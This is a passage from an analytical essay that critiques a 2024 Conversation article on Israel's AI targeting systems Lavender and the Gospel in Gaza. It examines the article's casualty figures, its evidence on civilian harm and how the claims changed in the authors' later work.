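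The Conversation article's figure of 766,000 injured, given alongside more than 34,000 dead, is almost certainly a mistake. It would mean that a third of Gaza's population had been injured by April 2024. Safa's *ورقة حقائق جديدة ترصد بالأرقام حصيلة 3 أعوام من حرب الإبادة* (2026), a Palestinian news agency's report on a fact sheet, gives 175,206 injured and 74,237 dead by October 2026. At the same ratio, 34,000 deaths would correspond to about 80,000 injured. The authors probably meant 76,600 and added a zero. The error doesn't affect their argument.

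### Running away and looking suspicious

People who flee move from place to place and hand their phones to relatives. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink's most original argument is that Lavender has learned to associate this behaviour with Hamas, so civilians become targets by trying to survive.

They attribute this to the reports on Lavender, but the examples come from the 2021 book. It is also doubtful that moving house added much to a person's rating. By late November 2023, 1.7 million of Gaza's 2.3 million people had fled their homes. If moving had raised ratings heavily, the list should have included much of the population, but at its peak it held about 1.6 percent. Moving could still have had a small effect, since software trained on peacetime habits could produce wrong ratings once war changed those habits. RUSI found no sign that the IDF corrected its models while using them.

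B. blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on phones that had been passed on to other people. In those cases the software misidentified who was carrying the phone, which is a different problem from treating a change of phone as suspicious. Another source said that people in Gaza "change phones all the time" in war and may give one to a friend or a wife. So the authors are right that fleeing could make a civilian a target, and they had first-hand testimony for it, but they chose the explanation with the weaker evidence.

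### Two cases and "psychic imprisonment"

The article illustrates its argument with the stories of two people. One is Shorouk al-Rantisi, who reportedly lay under rubble after an air strike on Jabalia refugee camp, waited 12 days for an operation, had it without painkillers, and then lived in another camp with no running water. Her story shows how harms compound, as the authors intend, but they don't connect the strike to any of the three systems. Much of her suffering came from shortages, and Israeli leaders' decision to shut off water and power to all of Gaza did not require AI targeting.

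Mosab Abu Toha, a poet, was fleeing when soldiers allegedly arrested and tortured him at a checkpoint. The article cites a New York Times report that the IDF had wrongly identified him as Hamas using facial recognition and Google Photos. This case fits the claim more closely, because a computer's mistake seems to have led directly to violence against a civilian. But the technology is different from the rating and tracking that Abraham's officers describe, so the case is evidence about Israel's wider use of AI rather than about Lavender. The 2021 book does recommend feeding photos into a target machine, so the tools might share data, but nobody in Abraham's report says that they did. The article blurs this distinction when it says that "these AI-enabled systems" inform other forms of violence.

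The authors draw on these harms to describe "psychic imprisonment", in which people know the army is always watching but don't know which of their habits or physical features the machine will act on. People in this position can't make themselves safe by behaving innocently, because they don't know which behaviour the software classes as innocent. Someone might leave a WhatsApp group, stop visiting a cousin, or keep a broken phone because a new one seems dangerous.

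The idea is plausible, but the article offers no testimony for it, and neither al-Rantisi's story nor Abu Toha's is about this kind of fear. Interviews in Gaza could test it by asking what people believed the army was looking for and what they stopped doing as a result. Researchers would also have to separate this fear from the fear of bombs and from the effects of the surveillance that people in Gaza had lived under for years before the war. Knowing when people changed their behaviour would help. Abraham revealed Lavender's existence on 3 April 2024, and almost half of the deaths up to then had come in the first six weeks. People could fear surveillance during those weeks, but they could hardly fear a rating they had never heard of. If the authors are right, people's behaviour should have changed as word of the ratings spread.

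## How was the article received, and how did the authors develop it?

Other websites reprinted the article, but hardly anyone seems to have argued with it in print. Informed Comment, the historian Juan Cole's site on the Middle East, ran it on 24 April 2024 and replaced "in unprecedented ways" in the headline with "radically". Asia Times also ran it, with American spelling. The Conversation lets editors reprint its articles for free under a Creative Commons licence, so the reprints show that the article reached more readers, but not that anyone checked it or agreed with it. Both sites kept the figure of 766,000 injured and the authors' misprint of +972 Magazine's name as "+927".

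Much of the other publicity came from the authors' colleagues. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht programme that Gould leads, posted a summary largely in the article's own words. Gould and Arentze also presented a paper on Israel's AI targeting at an academic workshop in Istanbul. Citations of the article in scholarly work or policy papers are hard to find. Utrecht University lists it under "popularising publications", separately from Gould's scholarly work, and academics who want to cite the group can use its journal papers instead.

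Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal or a correction. The IDF issued its denials in response to +972 and the Guardian, and Cox was objecting to Elliott, so neither was responding to Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink. The most direct challenge came from an Asia Times reader, who commented that being 90 percent confident of a target "is far better than the alternative" and asked whether the authors would prefer carpet bombing. The reader accused them of misrepresenting an effort to spare civilians as a scheme to kill more of them.

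The comment raises the question of what the authors are comparing Lavender with, which they never answer. If the army would otherwise have bombed whole neighbourhoods, a list with one name in ten wrong might have saved lives. But compared with the army's earlier practice of bombing only senior militants in their homes, Lavender helped it attack far more families.

### Two other articles in The Conversation

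The Conversation published two more articles about Lavender that April, and both authors also warned about speed and weak oversight. Natasha Karner's, published on 11 April, is mainly about rules. Karner pointed out that the United Nations had discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years without producing binding rules on military AI. She added that some Israeli start-ups were reportedly using Gaza as a selling point, a commercial angle that Gould and her co-authors took up only later. She also wrote that Lavender "loosened the targeting criteria", although in Abraham's account the army loosened them.

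Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London offered better evidence about speed in another article on the Gaza war. She cited a Bloomberg report on Project Maven, an American military AI programme. An operator could sign off up to 80 targets an hour with the software, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. A US officer described the work as "Accept. Accept, Accept". These figures come from a different army and reporter, so they support the claim about hurried review without relying on Abraham's sources. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink mention Maven only in passing. Schwarz also warned that it was difficult to verify independently how far Israel had used its systems, or how they worked.

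Karner and Schwarz discuss civilians mostly as people whom a strike might kill, by mistake or because they are near the target, and neither tells the story of an individual person in Gaza. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink also asked what happens to those who survive. They wrote about al-Rantisi's wait for surgery, Abu Toha's arrest, the danger of fleeing, and the fear of a system whose rules nobody knows. Their article added this discussion of survivors, though it is also the part with the thinnest evidence.

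The agreement between the three articles is weaker support than it may look, because all of them depend heavily on the same six officers. Schwarz is also something of a colleague, since Utrecht University lists her among the scholars its algorithmic warfare project works with. She and Hoijtink later wrote *Myth, power, and agency* with five others (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025).

Gould had reached her main conclusion before Abraham revealed Lavender. Utrecht University's profile of her lists an interview in the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf from 13 December 2023, headlined with the claim that smarter technology leads to more civilian deaths. Later that month she and two colleagues spoke to a podcast, The Green Planet Monitor's *Algorithmic Warfare*, whose introduction already included the claim that the Gospel had raised output "from fifty a year to 100 a day." Gould had also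 spent years studying the harm done by Western air strikes, particularly a Dutch one on the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015. So the April article applied an existing argument to new testimony. This may help explain why the authors accepted figures that suited the argument so well, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### From officers to companies

In the April article, the authors concentrate on the officer who approves a target and the civilian who suffers the result. Their longer Dutch article, published in De Groene Amsterdammer on 24 July 2024 and in the Belgian magazine Knack on 10 August, turns to the people who build and sell the technology.

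According to Utrecht University's summary, *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, the authors traced the IDF's systems to a long history of mass surveillance, earlier operations and cooperation with industry. They described a global "military-industrial-commercial complex" that supplies the IDF and other armies and affects the wars in Yemen, Iraq, Syria and Ukraine. The history is a useful addition because an army can't rate most of a population of 2.3 million unless it already holds data on them. Some of the decisions that made Lavender possible therefore came well before the war.

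The authors' account predates their work on Israel. Gould and Hoijtink had earlier examined how the Dutch military experiments with new technology, and all three wrote a 2024 book chapter on the development of drone swarms in the Netherlands, which also has "military-industrial-commercial complex" in its title.

They also argue that people pass responsibility for the harm to the technology, to its users, or to both. Gould expanded on this in *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?*, a 2025 Utrecht University interview. She said that officers often blame the technology, companies argue that they can't control how customers use it, and governments often deny using it at all. She named Google, Microsoft and Palantir as companies working more closely with armed forces in wars like those in Gaza and Ukraine. On the Dutch radio station BNR, Hoijtink also stressed the importance of these three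 companies.

This is a convincing description of how people avoid blame, but it only partly fits Lavender. The IDF has confirmed that Lavender exists but disputes accounts of what it does. And responsibility for the army's rules on homes and bystanders is fairly clear, because it lies with the commanders who made them, even if outsiders don't know all their names.

Blame is harder to assign when the error is in the software. Suppose Lavender marks a rescue worker because someone included civil defence staff in its training data. The officer who approves the name and the person who chose the data may each know nothing about what the other did. Even then, Abraham's source described a military team, not a company, training the system. A firm that stores surveillance data for an army may share responsibility for how the army uses it, but that is a different charge from designing software that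 marks people for attack. Gould did not say in the interview which company's products the IDF had used for Lavender or the Gospel.

The only remedy the April article proposes is a change of focus. The Utrecht researchers have made more practical proposals to their own government. Intimacies of Remote Warfare and civil society groups gave the Dutch defence ministry a second round of 16 recommendations on transparency and accountability for civilian harm.

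### What happened to the figures

The authors' best-known numbers changed as they and their university repeated them.

| Claim | Conversation article, April 2024 | Utrecht's summary of the Dutch article, 2024 | Gould's interview, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in targets | From 50 a year to 100 in one day | From 50 buildings a year to 100 a day | About 50 a year before the war, up to 100 a day during it |
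| Time for checking | One officer "would invest 20 seconds" | Officers "have just 20 seconds" | Officers "had just 20 seconds" |
| People injured | 766,000 | 90,830 | No figure |
| Destruction | 60 percent of buildings damaged or destroyed | 60 percent of civilian infrastructure destroyed | No figure |
| New kinds of harm | "Likely" | Targeting practices introduce them | "Possibly" |

Only the number of injured clearly improved. The summary gives 90,830, which is plausible given the 39,324 deaths it reports, but the version in The Conversation still gives 766,000.

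The 20-second claim grew stronger with each telling. By 2025 Gould was saying that "Israeli officers" had 20 seconds to verify the information and decide whether a target was legitimate. This turns B.'s estimate into a time limit for the whole army. It also makes the system sound less flexible than it was, because a limit would prevent officers from looking longer, whereas B. apparently saw no point in doing so.

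In the comparison of targets, Gould's 2025 version wrongly moves Kochavi's figure of 100 a day from the war of May 2021 to the one that began in October 2023, so a reader would conclude that the rise happened after 7 October. Kochavi also said nothing to support the summary's change from "targets" to "buildings". The summary is unsigned, and the authors may not have chosen its wording, but the university prints the 2025 version as a direct quotation from Gould.

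She was more careful about new kinds of harm, calling them possible and saying "we will explore this further", but she also said that she and her colleagues were already observing "psychic imprisonment". In the interview, she said that faster targeting is "likely to increase civilian harm", but the university paraphrased her as saying that it "inevitably" leads to more deaths.

The account of how civilians become targets improved in one respect. Knack wrote in its headline that when the bomb falls, you know only that it has hit the mobile phone, not who was holding it. B. called this error the most common. But the idea that changing phones itself looks suspicious persisted elsewhere. In November 2025 the Dutch broadcaster WNL presented an item featuring Gould with the claim that AI had mistaken people with a new SIM card for Hamas fighters.

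### The grant and the journal paper

In 2025 Gould and Hoijtink won a grant from the Flemish Research Foundation for *Tracing the Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*. The grant pays for a doctoral researcher and for fieldwork in Ukraine, in Gaza and among technologically advanced militaries. Their questions are largely those that the April article left open: how governments and companies work together, how people program the algorithms, how reliable the data are, and who is responsible for the harm.

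Comparing two wars could also help separate the effects of software from those of Israeli policy. If AI itself reduces human review, officers elsewhere should describe something like B.'s routine even under stricter rules. If they don't, the Israeli army's orders become the more likely explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because the two wars differ in so many other ways, but it would be a better test than more testimony from Gaza alone. Arentze's related doctoral research at Utrecht University covers the use of algorithmic technologies in Afghanistan, Ukraine and Gaza and their effect on civilian harm.

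*Tracing Algorithmic Harm*, by all three authors, is the fullest academic version of the argument. The University of Antwerp lists it in Critical Studies on Security, volume 14, issue 3 (2026), pages 649 to 674. Gould had already discussed it in *The Algorithmic Kill Chain*, an episode of the podcast Intelligence Explosion that Podchaser (2025) dates to 25 September 2025. According to the podcast's description, the paper follows military AI from its design in technology companies, through its deployment, to its consequences for civilians.

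The description gives Project Maven and Microsoft Azure as examples of deployment, but Maven recommends targets to American forces, while Azure is a commercial cloud service that all sorts of organisations rent. Grouping them makes sense when studying who supplies a war, but less when studying who selects the targets. To trace one death in Gaza back to a company, researchers would need to know which strike caused it, whether software had recommended the target, what data the recommendation used, and whose service processed it. A more modest and achievable aim is to use interviews with officers and survivors to show how these parts usually fit together.

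Since then the authors have written more about companies and about wars other than the one in Gaza. The three published a Dutch article in November 2025 whose title calls war a testing ground for military AI. In March 2026 Hoijtink wrote a piece in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard on the military role of AI companies, under a headline that calls war a digital service. She also published a paper that year on the "tech oligarchy" and its ties to the military.

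Gould spoke to the investigative website Follow the Money in May 2026. Marinescu, in *Artificial Intelligence decides who dies*, reports her warning that militaries increasingly outsource the analysis of surveillance data to algorithms. According to his account of the website's analysis, AI turns people into data points and dehumanises those who decide on attacks. In April 2024, Gould and her co-authors had said that it dehumanises the people under attack. The difference may only be due to loose paraphrasing, but B.'s remark about the machine's coldness suggests that AI can dehumanise both groups.
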